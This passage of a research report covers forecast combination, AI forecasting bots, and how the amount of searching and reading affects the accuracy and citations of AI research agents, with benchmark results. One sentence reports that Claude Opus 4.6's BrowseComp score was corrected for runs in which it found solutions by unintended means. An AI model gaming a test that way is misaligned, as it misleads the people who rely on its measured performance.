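and the other forecast gets the remainder. With the true values of s₁, s₂ and r, this can never do worse than a plain average. In practice it often does. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the name of the puzzle to Stock and Watson, who used it in 2004 for the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones.

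In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research and concluded that simple ways of combining forecasts are still hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly data.

A plain average can beat a weighted one largely because analysts have to estimate the weights from past errors, and those estimates are noisy. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes an analysis by Smith and Wallis showing that a plain average can be more accurate if the best weights are close to equal, because estimating them then adds little.

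The track record needed to weight forecasters well depends on how much their accuracy differs. Suppose two forecasters have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give a mean squared error of 0.6, compared with 0.625 for a plain average. If the analyst estimates the variances from T past forecasts by each person, mistakes in the weights add roughly 0.58/T to the error. Weighting then beats the plain average only after about two dozen forecasts, or six years of quarterly surveys, and even perfect weights would cut the error by only 4%. If the variances are 1 and 4, the best weights cut the error from 1.25 to 0.8, and two past forecasts are enough for weighting to beat the plain average on average.

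The problem gets much worse with more forecasters. Finding the best weights for fifty economists requires estimating 50 variances and 1,225 covariances, and a quarterly survey adds only four observations a year. The estimated weights can then be further from the best weights than equal weights are. Forecasters' abilities also change when the economy does, so a longer record is not always more informative.

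Weighting forecasts may still be useful. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that variability in the underlying forecasting models can easily hide even large differences due to the weights. A study that finds no benefit from weighting may therefore have failed to detect one. Wang and colleagues note that inaccurate forecasts can make a plain average worse, so someone still has to decide which forecasters to include.

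### Evidence for weighting by performance

The strongest claims for weighting come from expert judgement about risks, such as the chance that a volcano will erupt or a dam will fail. Roger Cooke's "classical model" first gives experts about ten calibration questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, experts estimate the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the true value.

The analyst scores these ranges on how well they match the answers and how narrow they are, then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose ranges match too poorly get zero weight. On ten questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss one answer can score 0.68 for accuracy, while one whose ranges miss six, three on each side, scores about 0.002. A few experts can therefore end up with nearly all the weight.

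Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the model in 2017 on 33 studies. They repeatedly calculated weights from 80% of the calibration questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.

However, the test used the same product of accuracy and narrowness that determines the weights. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted ranges were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but scored only about three quarters as high on statistical accuracy. Someone who cares mainly about calibration might reasonably prefer equal weights. Robert Clemen had earlier held out one question at a time in 14 studies and found no significant advantage for performance weights. Cooke's group objected that this kind of test is biased against performance weighting. Performance weighting also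 needs calibration questions that resemble the real ones, and these can be hard to find.

David Budescu and Eva Chen weight people by their contribution, which is how much worse the crowd's score would be without them. In the inflation example, the economists who said 3% and 7% were both wrong by two points. Without the 7% forecast, the squared error of the average would rise from 1 to 6.25, but without the 3% forecast it would fall to 0.25. Only the economist who said 7% made a positive contribution, because that forecast offset the others' errors.

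Budescu and Chen drop everyone whose average contribution is negative and weight the rest by the size of their contribution. With 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events, this beat both the plain average and weights based on individual accuracy. It also did well on the European Central Bank's survey of economists, although Genre and colleagues had found that few schemes could beat the plain average on the same survey's forecasts of growth and unemployment. One difference is that contribution weights reward people for differing usefully from the crowd without requiring an estimate of every covariance. The method still needs enough questions to tell whether someone who disagreed with the crowd was useful or just lucky.

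From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence agencies' research arm ran a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which thousands of volunteers answered the same questions. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analysed forecasts of 261 events from the tournament and found that the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was less accurate than a prediction market. They then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the combined probabilities to correct their calibration. After these changes, the forecasts of volunteers who worked in teams were more accurate than the market, though it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the weights.

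Each year, the tournament's organisers also named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". About 70% of them were still in the top group a year later, a far better record of persistence than Sohn's. They had answered many questions, so luck had less influence on who was chosen. But the organisers put them in teams together, which probably improved their forecasts, so ability alone probably doesn't explain their persistence.

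### Teams of AI forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a similar contest for AI forecasting programs, or bots, and has ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. The results are the clearest comparison so far between a group of the best AI systems and a group of all of them. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals.

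On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −12.08 means the full crowd typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 11% lower than the professionals did. The top ten's probability was about 0.3% lower.

Metaculus had looked at team size in more detail in the spring. It ranked the bots on about 200 questions that the professionals had not answered, then tested teams of the top-ranked bots on 99 that the professionals had answered, so no bot got into a team through luck on the test questions. The best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, with no clear difference between them. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

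For yes-or-no questions the teams used the median forecast, so a few extreme answers could not have caused the decline. The larger teams must have contained many bots that were wrong in similar ways. Even the better bots were not very independent, since the ten highest-ranked outside bots whose makers answered a survey all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. This may be why a team of ten did no better than a team of two.

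In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) describes the top individual AI systems as equal to or better than the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the leading systems on one benchmark may be copying market prices. This matters for averaging because a bot that repeats the market price adds no information to an average that already includes it.

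### More news articles, worse forecasts

A bot also has to decide how many news articles to read before it forecasts. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested this with small language models on 500 questions with known outcomes, using only articles from before each forecast date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

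| Method, using the same small model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No articles | 0.159 |
| Up to ten relevant articles, read together | 0.250 |
| One forecast per article, then the median | 0.222 |
| Up to five highly relevant articles, with a reminder about base rates | 0.184 |

Reading the news made the forecasts much worse. Only 15% of the events happened, and a forecaster who said 15% every time would have scored 0.127. The model's average forecast rose from about 0.20 when it found no relevant articles to 0.46 when it had three to five. News coverage tends to discuss events that might happen, so the articles shared a bias towards yes. The articles made the model slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones, but it treated each article as strong evidence that the event would happen.

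Using fewer, more relevant articles helped, but Lu and Zhang changed the instructions at the same time, so the reminder about base rates may explain some of the improvement. The models were also small and much less capable than those in the best bots.

Stronger models may gain more from reading, but additional reading eventually stops helping. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), extracts from news articles greatly improved accuracy, but the improvement levelled off at about five extracts, both for a small model and for one with 120 billion parameters. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found no consistent benefit from giving models the whole sequence of news on a question instead of only the latest item, and the longer sequence often made their updates worse.

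How recent articles are may matter more than how many there are. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) got better forecasts from a news service with up-to-date articles than from a search tool that sometimes returned articles several years old. The old articles often confused the model even when it could see their dates. Differences among current search tools are harder to find. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same model and different search setups, and no setup was clearly the best.

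Drawing on several search services could still help, because each may find articles that the others miss. In the autumn 2025 tournament, bots with more research sources tended to score higher (correlation 0.42). In Metaculus's survey after the spring 2026 tournament, the correlation was only 0.19, which chance could explain. Neither survey can separate the effect of the extra sources from the skill and effort of the people who added them.

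## How many passages and searches an AI system should read

The forecasting model that read up to ten news articles did worse than the same model reading none. Systems that answer factual questions face a similar trade-off. Each additional passage that a search returns makes the model more likely to see the answer, but also more likely to pick up a wrong name or number from text that only looks relevant.

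A simple calculation separates the two effects. Let h be the probability that at least one of the passages contains the answer, and a the probability that the model then reports it correctly. If the model cannot answer from memory, its accuracy is

h × a

Reading another passage helps if it raises h by a larger percentage than it lowers a. The table uses invented figures for a strong search tool, which usually ranks the right passage first, and a weak one, which often ranks it lower or misses it. With either tool, the model is right 90% of the time when it reads a single passage that contains the answer, and that figure falls by three percentage points with each further passage.

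| Passages read | Strong tool: answer present | Strong tool: accuracy | Weak tool: answer present | Weak tool: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72.0% | 30% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 84% | 73.1% | 40% | 34.8% |
| 3 | 86% | 72.2% | 47% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 87% | 70.5% | 52% | 42.1% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 68.3% | 56% | 43.7% |

With the strong tool, the model should stop after two passages. With the weak one, even the fifth passage is worth reading.

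### Strong and weak search tools

*A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Killingback, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in small models meant to run on phones. The system uses one model both to find Wikipedia passages of about 100 words and to answer questions from them. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the smaller version gave exactly the right answer 34.3% of the time with one passage, 33.8% with two and 29.3% with five. On TriviaQA, another question set, its score rose from 51.5% with one passage to a peak of 51.8% with two, then fell to 48.2% with five.

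The best number of passages depended on the search tool. With ColBERT, a good tool but weaker than Killingback and colleagues' own, accuracy peaked at about three passages. With BM25, an older method that matches words and was by far the weakest of the three, accuracy was still rising at five. The researchers attribute the difference to the ratio of signal to noise. If the first passage usually contains the answer, later ones mostly dilute it, but if the first is often useless, there is no signal to dilute and a second can only help.

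They did not test this theory directly. The model might instead have been unable to handle many passages, since they had trained it on one to three at a time. But when the same model answered from ColBERT's passages, it did best with four, and its score on Natural Questions rose from 29.7% to 33.3%, so it could evidently use several passages when the first was less reliable. More importantly, the pattern may not hold for bigger models. Theirs had 135 million and 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a more capable model may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

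### Related and unrelated documents

Research on older models had already found that the position and topic of extra text matter as well as its amount. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) reported that models used a fact best when it was near the start or end of a long input and often missed it in the middle. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu et al., 2024) found that passages on the right topic but without the answer lowered accuracy, while random documents did little harm and sometimes helped.

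*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) again compared related and unrelated documents, with newer models and much longer texts. Each of its 270 questions has its answer in one document, typically about 28 pages long. The researchers gave the models that document alone, or together with two or four others of 10 to 40 pages each. The related documents covered the same topic, and the researchers had checked that they did not contain the answer. The unrelated documents had served as the related documents for other questions, so they were about equally long.

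| Documents in the input | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source alone | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Source and two unrelated | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Source and two related | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Source and four unrelated | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Source and four related | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Averaged over the three models, four related documents lowered scores by 4.2 percentage points and four unrelated ones by 2.5. The evidence that related documents do more harm than unrelated ones is weak. It comes mainly from GPT-5 mini. Luo and colleagues chose that model for their main claim because its scores varied most between conditions, and choosing a model that way favours finding an effect. Gemini did slightly better with four related documents than with four unrelated ones. The inputs with related documents were also 6 to 11% longer at the median,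 and the researchers ran each condition only once.

The results show more clearly that distracting documents now do little harm on questions like these. Even GPT-5 mini lost only 5.6 points when four related documents, roughly 90 pages, surrounded the right one. By the formula above, adding those four would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of having the right document from 80% to more than about 86%. An agent that is unsure whether it has found the right document should therefore usually keep looking.

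### Searching for one hidden fact

BrowseComp, a test OpenAI published in 2025, measures how well agents keep searching. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find in one search. In one published example, the agent must identify Plastic Man from the clues that he is a humorous fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, got help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes.

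OpenRouter, which sells access to AI models and search services, ran the test in August 2026 with different limits on the number of search turns. The table shows the share of correct answers, taken from OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* leaderboard.

| Model and search service | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% |
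| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Parallel | 20.0% | 35.2% | 69.1% |

Some of this gain comes from having enough turns to finish. When the agent had only one turn for the Plastic Man question, it ran two broad searches and stopped without answering, which counts as wrong. OpenRouter also earns money when people search more, and it did not ask every configuration the same number of questions. But the gains are far too large for these problems to explain fully, and they continue well beyond the first few turns. For Claude Opus 5, going from five turns to 25 raised the cost per question from $0.51 to $0.99.

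Agents searching the live web can differ both in what their search engines find and in how they use it. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore had agents answer 830 BrowseComp questions by searching a fixed set of about 100,000 documents. At three increasing levels of reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B made about 2, 14 and 24 searches per question and answered 13.4%, 29.9% and 34.6% correctly. The first 12 or so additional searches came with a gain of 16.5 percentage points, and the next 10 with a gain of 4.7. More reasoning may account for part of both gains, because the model also thought longer at each higher level.

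*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) isolates the effect of searching somewhat better, by making the model GLM-4.5 continue after it had tried to stop. This more than doubled its tool use and raised its BrowseComp accuracy from 19% to 27%, though further calls brought smaller gains. Raising the limit on tool calls helped less, because models often stopped long before reaching it. Model size can matter too. On a version of the test that includes images, *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) found that a model with 235 billion parameters gained more from extra turns than one with 8 billion.

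A better search tool can help more than additional searches. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, replacing BM25 with a modern search model raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%, while its searches fell from 23.2 to 21.7 per question. GPT-4.1, which normally saw only the opening of each document, also improved when it could open whole documents. It did so about twice per question, and its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

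GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when the researchers gave it only the documents that people had marked as evidence, about six per question. This is an upper limit, because no agent can know in advance which documents those are. It shows that the model failed mainly at finding the evidence, which more searching can remedy. Newer agents have closed most of the gap. In October 2026 Steel.dev, which collects published scores, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% on the original BrowseComp.

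### Citations that do not support the sentence

More searching may have the opposite effect on long reports. In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, published a test of citations in reports by 14 language models. The authors work at the consultancy PwC, and they drew 130 research questions from BrowseComp and from DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing. A program split each report into sentences and paired every sentence with each of its citations. Each pair then went through three checks:

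- whether the link opened a page;
- whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence, as judged by a language model;
- whether the page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence, again as judged by a language model, with anything contradicted, missing or uncertain counting as a failure.

Among the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were relevant. But the cited page supported the sentence in between 38.9% (GPT-5 Mini) and 76.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) of sentence-citation pairs. The three open-weight models scored between 24.4% and 51.4%, and they produced a usable cited report in at most 40% of attempts. A reader who finds that a cited page is relevant therefore has little assurance that it contains the claim.

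Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two models. The table gives the share of pairs in which the page supported the sentence.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

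The rates of working links and relevant pages both stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that information overload left the models able to pick suitable pages but unable to keep track of what each one contained. The average fall of 42% reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude). Relative to their starting levels, GPT-5.4 fell by 79% and Claude by 28%.

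### How far to trust the decline

The samples may be very small. Onweller and colleagues do not say how many citations they checked at each depth, but 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, and 80% could be as few as 4 out of 5. With 14 citations, the 95% interval around 78.6% would run from about 52% to 92%. Claude's figures for 10 and 100 calls would fit 39 and 46 citations. If those were the sample sizes, chance could explain the difference between the two figures, but GPT-5.4's overall fall is too large for chance to explain. The main comparison also probably used fewer than 130 questions per model, because success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are possible with 30 questions but not with 130.

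The results also do not fit together well. In the main comparison, where the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, 47.7% of GPT-5.4's citations passed the third check. In the depth test, the same model's rate was 35.5% at 70 calls and 16.7% at 150. Something other than depth must have differed between the two tests and changed the rate by at least ten points. Most of GPT-5.4's decline in the depth test occurred between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. From 10 to 100, where overload should have grown steadily, its rate fell only 9 points. The researchers set a maximum number of calls, so the models may have made fewer than the table shows.

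A more serious problem is that the scoring method can penalise synthesis even when the citations are right. Suppose a report states that sales rose in France and fell in Spain, and cites one page for each country. The method checks the whole sentence against each page separately, and neither page supports all of it, so both checks can fail. The method also applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, including any that the writer meant as background or inference. If deeper research leads a model to combine more pages in a sentence, or to write longer passages between citations, its score will fall even if it makes no more errors.

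Other methods of checking citations give quite different scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites DeepResearch Bench results in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. The best system on another test, DRACO, scored only 65% for citation quality. The earlier research on smoothing found that, within any one system, citing more documents made almost no difference to how faithfully the report represented them.

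None of these checks measures whether the sentences are true. A model may write something correct and cite the wrong page, or accurately repeat a page that is wrong. GPT-5.4's 16.7% therefore does not mean that five sixths of its statements were false. The decline in the share of supported citations is reasonable to believe because it occurred in both models, but the figures are a poor guide to how large it would be for another agent. Newer models have since replaced both tested models.

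### Why finding and citing respond differently

Searching more widely can help an agent find a single fact, even if it makes a written report worse. On BrowseComp, an agent needs to reach the right page only once, and it can then check the answer against the clues in the question. Unhelpful pages take time and money, but they don't lower the score unless they mislead the agent. If each search had an independent 10% chance of reaching the right page, five searches would succeed 41% of the time and 25 would succeed 93% of the time.

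An agent writing a report has to track which page supports each of perhaps a hundred claims. Each page it reads adds facts that resemble the ones it already has, and finding a good page does not fix a wrong citation elsewhere. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* finds that an agent looking for a fact typically fails by stopping too early or relying on search extracts, while one writing a report overlooks contradictions or fills gaps with claims that none of its sources support.

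Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 83.7% of BrowseComp questions alone and 86.6% as part of a team of agents, after correcting for runs in which it had found a solution by unintended means. But in the citation test, about 42% of its citations failed at the greatest depth.

Extensive searching doesn't necessarily make citations worse when the answer is short. In BrowseComp-Plus, o3 and GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question with the better search tool, and 92% and 83% of the documents they cited were ones that people had marked as evidence. GPT-4.1 made about nine searches per question, and 58% of the documents it cited were marked as evidence. These are different models, and citing a relevant document is easier than supporting every detail of a sentence. Still, the comparison suggests that citation problems arise when an agent combines what it has read, rather than simply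 from reading a lot.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined where mistakes enter in three open-source systems. In these systems, some agents extract or summarise pages, others turn the results into notes, and a lead agent writes the report. The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, and counted a mistake if the material did not support a sentence or if its citations were missing or incomplete.

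In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents contained a mistake, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in summaries that covered all the documents found for a query. Copying an extract is easier than writing a summary, which explains some of this gap. But in a second system, MS-Agent, the mistake rate was 0.9% for summaries of single documents and 61.6% for chapters written from many notes. The chapter writer used a larger model than the summariser, so a weaker model doesn't explain the chapters' higher rate.

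This is the best available evidence that synthesis itself makes attribution harder, but Hirsch and colleagues used only 20 questions. The language model that judged the sentences agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample of 50. Many of the mistakes were dropped citations rather than false statements. The lead agent in AI-Q introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports, and only about 31% of those were claims that its material did not support.

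The researchers then told the lead agent not to use information without a citation, and gave it the original extracts in place of other agents' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points, and the quality of the reports did not fall. The gain is modest, but it did not require the agents to search less.

A designer can therefore limit how much the agent searches separately from how much text it sees when it writes a given sentence. The designer can allow many searches, particularly when the search tool is weak or the fact is obscure, but should keep the text short, ideally only the few extracts that bear on the sentence, each with its link. Allowing fewer searches would also reduce the text, but the agent might miss evidence it needed.

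When *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) had one agent reflect on its draft and revise it, the agent made notably more claims, but the number of supported claims did not rise in proportion. A user looking for leads to check might accept a longer report like this, but one who will act on it without checking should not. Current tests give designers little help in balancing the number of claims against how well they are supported. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that BrowseComp's method of testing short, checkable answers does not carry over to reports with many claims, and that no benchmark yet traces a claim all the way from its citation to the cited passage and then to the reliability of the source.

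## Searching the whole web or a filtered collection

The designer of a research agent can let it search the whole web or only a collection filtered in advance, such as a set of medical textbooks. Filtering can raise precision, the share of search results relevant to the question. But it can also lower coverage, the chance that the collection contains the answer.

The earlier formula for accuracy was h × a. Here h is the coverage, c, times f, the probability that the search tool finds an answer that the collection contains, so accuracy is

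c × f × a

Suppose the web contains the answers to 98% of users' questions, the search tool finds 60% of those answers, and the model reports 90% of what the tool finds. Accuracy is then about 53%. A filter that removes mostly junk might lower the share of questions with available answers to 95% but raise the share of those answers the tool finds to 70%, which gives about 60% accuracy. A short list of excellent sites that answers only half of the questions cannot give more than 50% accuracy, however good the search tool and the model are.

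### Filtering out four fifths of the web

Early retrieval systems mostly searched Wikipedia. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built MassiveDS, a far larger collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, about 83% of them from general web pages. On TriviaQA, a small Llama 2 model answered 64.1% of questions correctly without searching, 72.9% with Wikipedia and 77.0% with MassiveDS. Accuracy kept rising as the collection grew.

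Searching Wikipedia and searching MassiveDS both gave a score of 34.6% on Natural Questions. Wikipedia was the ideal source for this benchmark because annotators had taken the answers from it, yet the more than a trillion tokens of other text in MassiveDS did not lower the score. The search tool still tended to pick passages from relevant sources.

A fast search of MassiveDS needs more than 12 terabytes of memory, which few research groups have. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, suspected that most of the web text in such collections was unnecessary. They built a smaller collection, CompactDS, starting from two cleaned subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. From the larger subset, they kept only pages that a classifier rated highly for educational value. This cut the web text from 894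 billion words to 172 billion. The classifier rates a page's text, not its publisher's reputation, so a good page on an unknown site can pass.

They then added eleven other sources, including Wikipedia, books, educational texts, mathematics, academic papers, code and the forums Stack Exchange and Reddit, bringing the total to 380 billion words. A fast, approximate search picks 1,000 candidate passages, and a stronger model reorders them. The whole search takes less than a second on one machine and uses about 4% of the memory that MassiveDS needs.

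Lyu and colleagues compared the two collections only on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Averaged over four subject groups, the same model scored about 76% with CompactDS and 75% with MassiveDS, although CompactDS is about a third of the size of MassiveDS. This does not isolate the effect of filtering, because CompactDS also had educational texts that MassiveDS lacked. MassiveDS was also partly filtered. Its makers found that extra quality filters had little effect, probably because its sources had already been through similar ones.

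### CompactDS against Google

Lyu and colleagues also compared CompactDS with Google Search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model.

| Benchmark | No search | Google | CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| MMLU Pro (harder, with ten choices) | 39.8 | 42.8 | 53.1 |
| AGI Eval (school and law entrance tests) | 56.2 | 59.7 | 58.9 |
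| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 51.4 | 55.9 |
| Average | 48.3 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

The comparison put Google at a disadvantage. To stop the model from finding the test questions online, the researchers deleted any paragraph from Google's results that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. In CompactDS, they deleted only paragraphs that overlapped heavily. Without the deletions, Google's score on MMLU Pro was 46.4%, still well below 53.1%. Many of the pages Google listed also blocked the researchers' program. An agent on the live web has the same problem, so it can read less of the web than it can search.

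Another experiment helps to separate coverage from precision. For each question, the researchers picked the three most helpful passages, those that made the model more likely to give the correct answer. With these, the score on MMLU Pro rose to 63.1% for CompactDS but only to 48.2% for Google, which is still below the 53.1% that CompactDS reached with ordinary search. The likely reason is that Google's passages came from at most ten pages per question, so the result shows the limits of a single search more than the limits of the web. CompactDS's 10-point gain suggests that it contained much useful text that the search tool failed to rank near the top.

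The advantage over Google may not hold for stronger models. With QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, the two tied on the hardest GPQA questions at 63.1%, and Google was slightly ahead on a set of 500 math problems, 94.0% to 93.2%.

All of these benchmarks consist of exam questions, and a filter for educational value keeps the kind of text that helps with exams. The same filter might discard a product recall notice or the minutes of a council meeting, and a fixed collection contains nothing published after it was built. The results therefore support using a filtered collection to answer questions about established knowledge, but provide little evidence about market research or current events.

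### Is any one source enough?

Lyu and colleagues had the model search each of the twelve sources separately, using only the first three passages. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages of correct answers.

| Collection searched | MMLU Pro | MATH | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 46.9 | 48.3 |
| Wikipedia (2018 copy) | 41.9 | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| Filtered web pages | 45.1 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
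| Educational texts | 47.4 | 45.9 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 44.1 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| All twelve sources | 47.7 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

Wikipedia helped little. The full collection had the best average, but its lead over the mathematics collection alone is small enough to be chance. On MATH, the mathematics collection did better than the full collection, so someone who knew that all the questions would be about mathematics could reasonably have searched only that. The educational texts nearly matched the full collection on MMLU Pro but gave no benefit on MATH.

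In tests by Lyu and colleagues, removing a single source from a broad collection usually did little harm, evidently because other sources covered the same ground. The average score fell by 1.2 points without mathematics and 0.7 without educational texts. For seven of the other sources, including Reddit, it changed by at most 0.1, although dropping user-generated pages could do more harm on other kinds of questions. Removing one collection of academic papers raised the average from 52.2 to 53.0. These results support the researchers' conclusion that diversity is critical better than their claim that removing even the weakest sources does damage.

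### Textbooks, PubMed and the open web

A short list of sources might work in medicine, which has well-established curated ones. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of medical questions. Textbooks gave the best result on one set of exam questions (76.7%), and StatPearls, a collection of reference articles for clinicians, gave the best on another (67.5%).

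But these two collections helped little on PubMedQA and BioASQ, which ask about findings in research papers. Nearly all the benefit there came from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. PubMed contains millions of articles. In *MRAG* (2026), a newer benchmark, the StatPearls collection has 9,330 articles and the textbook collection has 18 books. Even a reliable textbook may not mention the study that a question is about.

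With one of the search tools, Wikipedia scored 66.8% on BioASQ, higher than both medical collections, StatPearls (57.8%) and textbooks (55.5%). On a set of exam questions where no single collection helped, combining all four usually did, with changes from −1.5% to +5.0% depending on the search tool.

Those tests ask for short answers. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reach the conclusions of Cochrane reviews by searching the web themselves. The team works at universities and medical schools, not at the companies whose products it tested. It turned the aims of more than 9,000 reviews into questions, then split both the agents' answers and the reviewers' conclusions into single facts. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of an agent's facts that the review supports with the share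 of the reviewers' facts that the agent reports.

The researchers blocked the Cochrane reviews, along with search results published after them, so that agents could not copy the answer. The best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, then scored only 0.337. Blocking this material lowered the systems' scores by 0.020 to 0.172, which roughly measures how much a few excellent documents add when an agent can already search the rest of the web.

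Jung and colleagues also tested consumer products that could reach the reviews, including OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that many American doctors use, and Google's AI Overview, which summarises ordinary search results. Scores ranged from 0.361 to 0.522, and the answers were often incomplete and sometimes contradicted the review. Coverage was not the main obstacle, since the answer was available. The products use different models as well as different collections, so the test cannot show how much a curated medical collection helps.

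The low scores also don't mean most of the statements were false. A true statement counts against an agent if the review does not support it, and some of the reviews are decades old. Two experts who labelled the agents' facts agreed only 69% of the time.

### Fifty more studies for twelve Cochrane reviews

Systematic reviewers search very broadly because a missed study can change their conclusion, while an irrelevant one only takes time to reject. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) presents otto-SR, which uses language models to do much of the work of a review. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to screen studies and o3-mini to extract their data, according to *Otto-SR*, a UBC Wiki page for health librarians.

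In a test on 32,357 search results from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the eligible studies and rejected 97.9% of the rest. Graduate-level researchers following the usual procedure kept 81.7% and rejected 98.1%. The system then repeated and updated twelve Cochrane reviews in two days. The latest version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the published reviews. With the added studies, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

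Not all of the 50 extra studies were oversights by the original reviewers, because otto-SR also updated the reviews and some studies may have appeared after the original searches. According to the first version of the paper, the original reviewers probably missed a median of two studies per review. The three changes in significance also did not necessarily change the reviews' conclusions.

Otto-SR screened 146,276 search results to find those 114 studies, about 1,283 results per study. With so few relevant results, human reviewers have a strong reason to narrow the search in advance, but they may lose studies by doing so. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases as an alternative* compared Cochrane's standard search filter for randomised trials with a GPT model that read every title and abstract. The filter missed one article and let through many irrelevant ones,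 while the model missed none and rejected most of the irrelevant ones. When a model can read every result at low cost, a designer can search broadly and remove the irrelevant results afterwards.

People still have to check the system's selections. If otto-SR rejected 97.9% of ineligible studies here too, it would have let through about 3,070 of them, or 27 for every eligible study. In the Cochrane test, two people checked every discrepancy, so the changed results reflect the work of both the system and its human reviewers.

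### Objections to otto-SR

The developers ran these tests themselves, and according to UBC Wiki, the system was not publicly available to try. The claim that otto-SR did 12 work-years of work in two days assumes that each review takes one year, as *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out. The screening test treated the original reviews' decisions as correct, although the Cochrane test suggests that they can be wrong.

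Other systems have done worse. Across the papers collected in *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), language models that screened studies found a median of 88.4% of the relevant ones, and a median of 69.5% of the studies they selected were relevant. A system that found 88.4% of otto-SR's 114 studies would have missed about 13.

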